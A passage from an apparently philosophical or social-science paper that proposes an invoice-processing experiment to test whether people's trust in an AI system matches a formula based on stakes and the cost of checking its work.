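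An experiment could supply the missing quantities fairly cheaply. Participants would use an AI system to complete a batch of invoices, earning £10 if the batch is correct and losing £5 if it isn't, so the experimenter would know the gain and the loss without asking. Before starting, each participant would say how much of their money they will spend on checks, how likely they think success is with various amounts of checking, and how much they trust the system on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who is 60 per cent confident of success without checks has initial stakes of £4. If she plans to spend £1 on checks and expects this to raise her confidence steadily to 67 per cent, her stakes rise to £5, and with q = 2 the formula gives a trust level of 0.82. After estimating q from other batches, the experimenter can compare the formula's result with her own trust rating.

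The experimenter could then double the price of a check for half the participants. Some of them would plan fewer checks, or none, without having learned anything new about the system. If they also reported more trust, that would be good evidence that people think of trust in the way the formula defines it. If their reported trust stayed the same, the result would support the view that trust depends on why people don't check. Loi and colleagues could answer that a new price means a new context, so the two levels of trust shouldn't be compared. But a change in workload also changes what people give up to check AI at work, so with that restriction the model couldn't be used to tell whether the reviewers at a company like the one He and colleagues studied trust AI more than they did a year ago.
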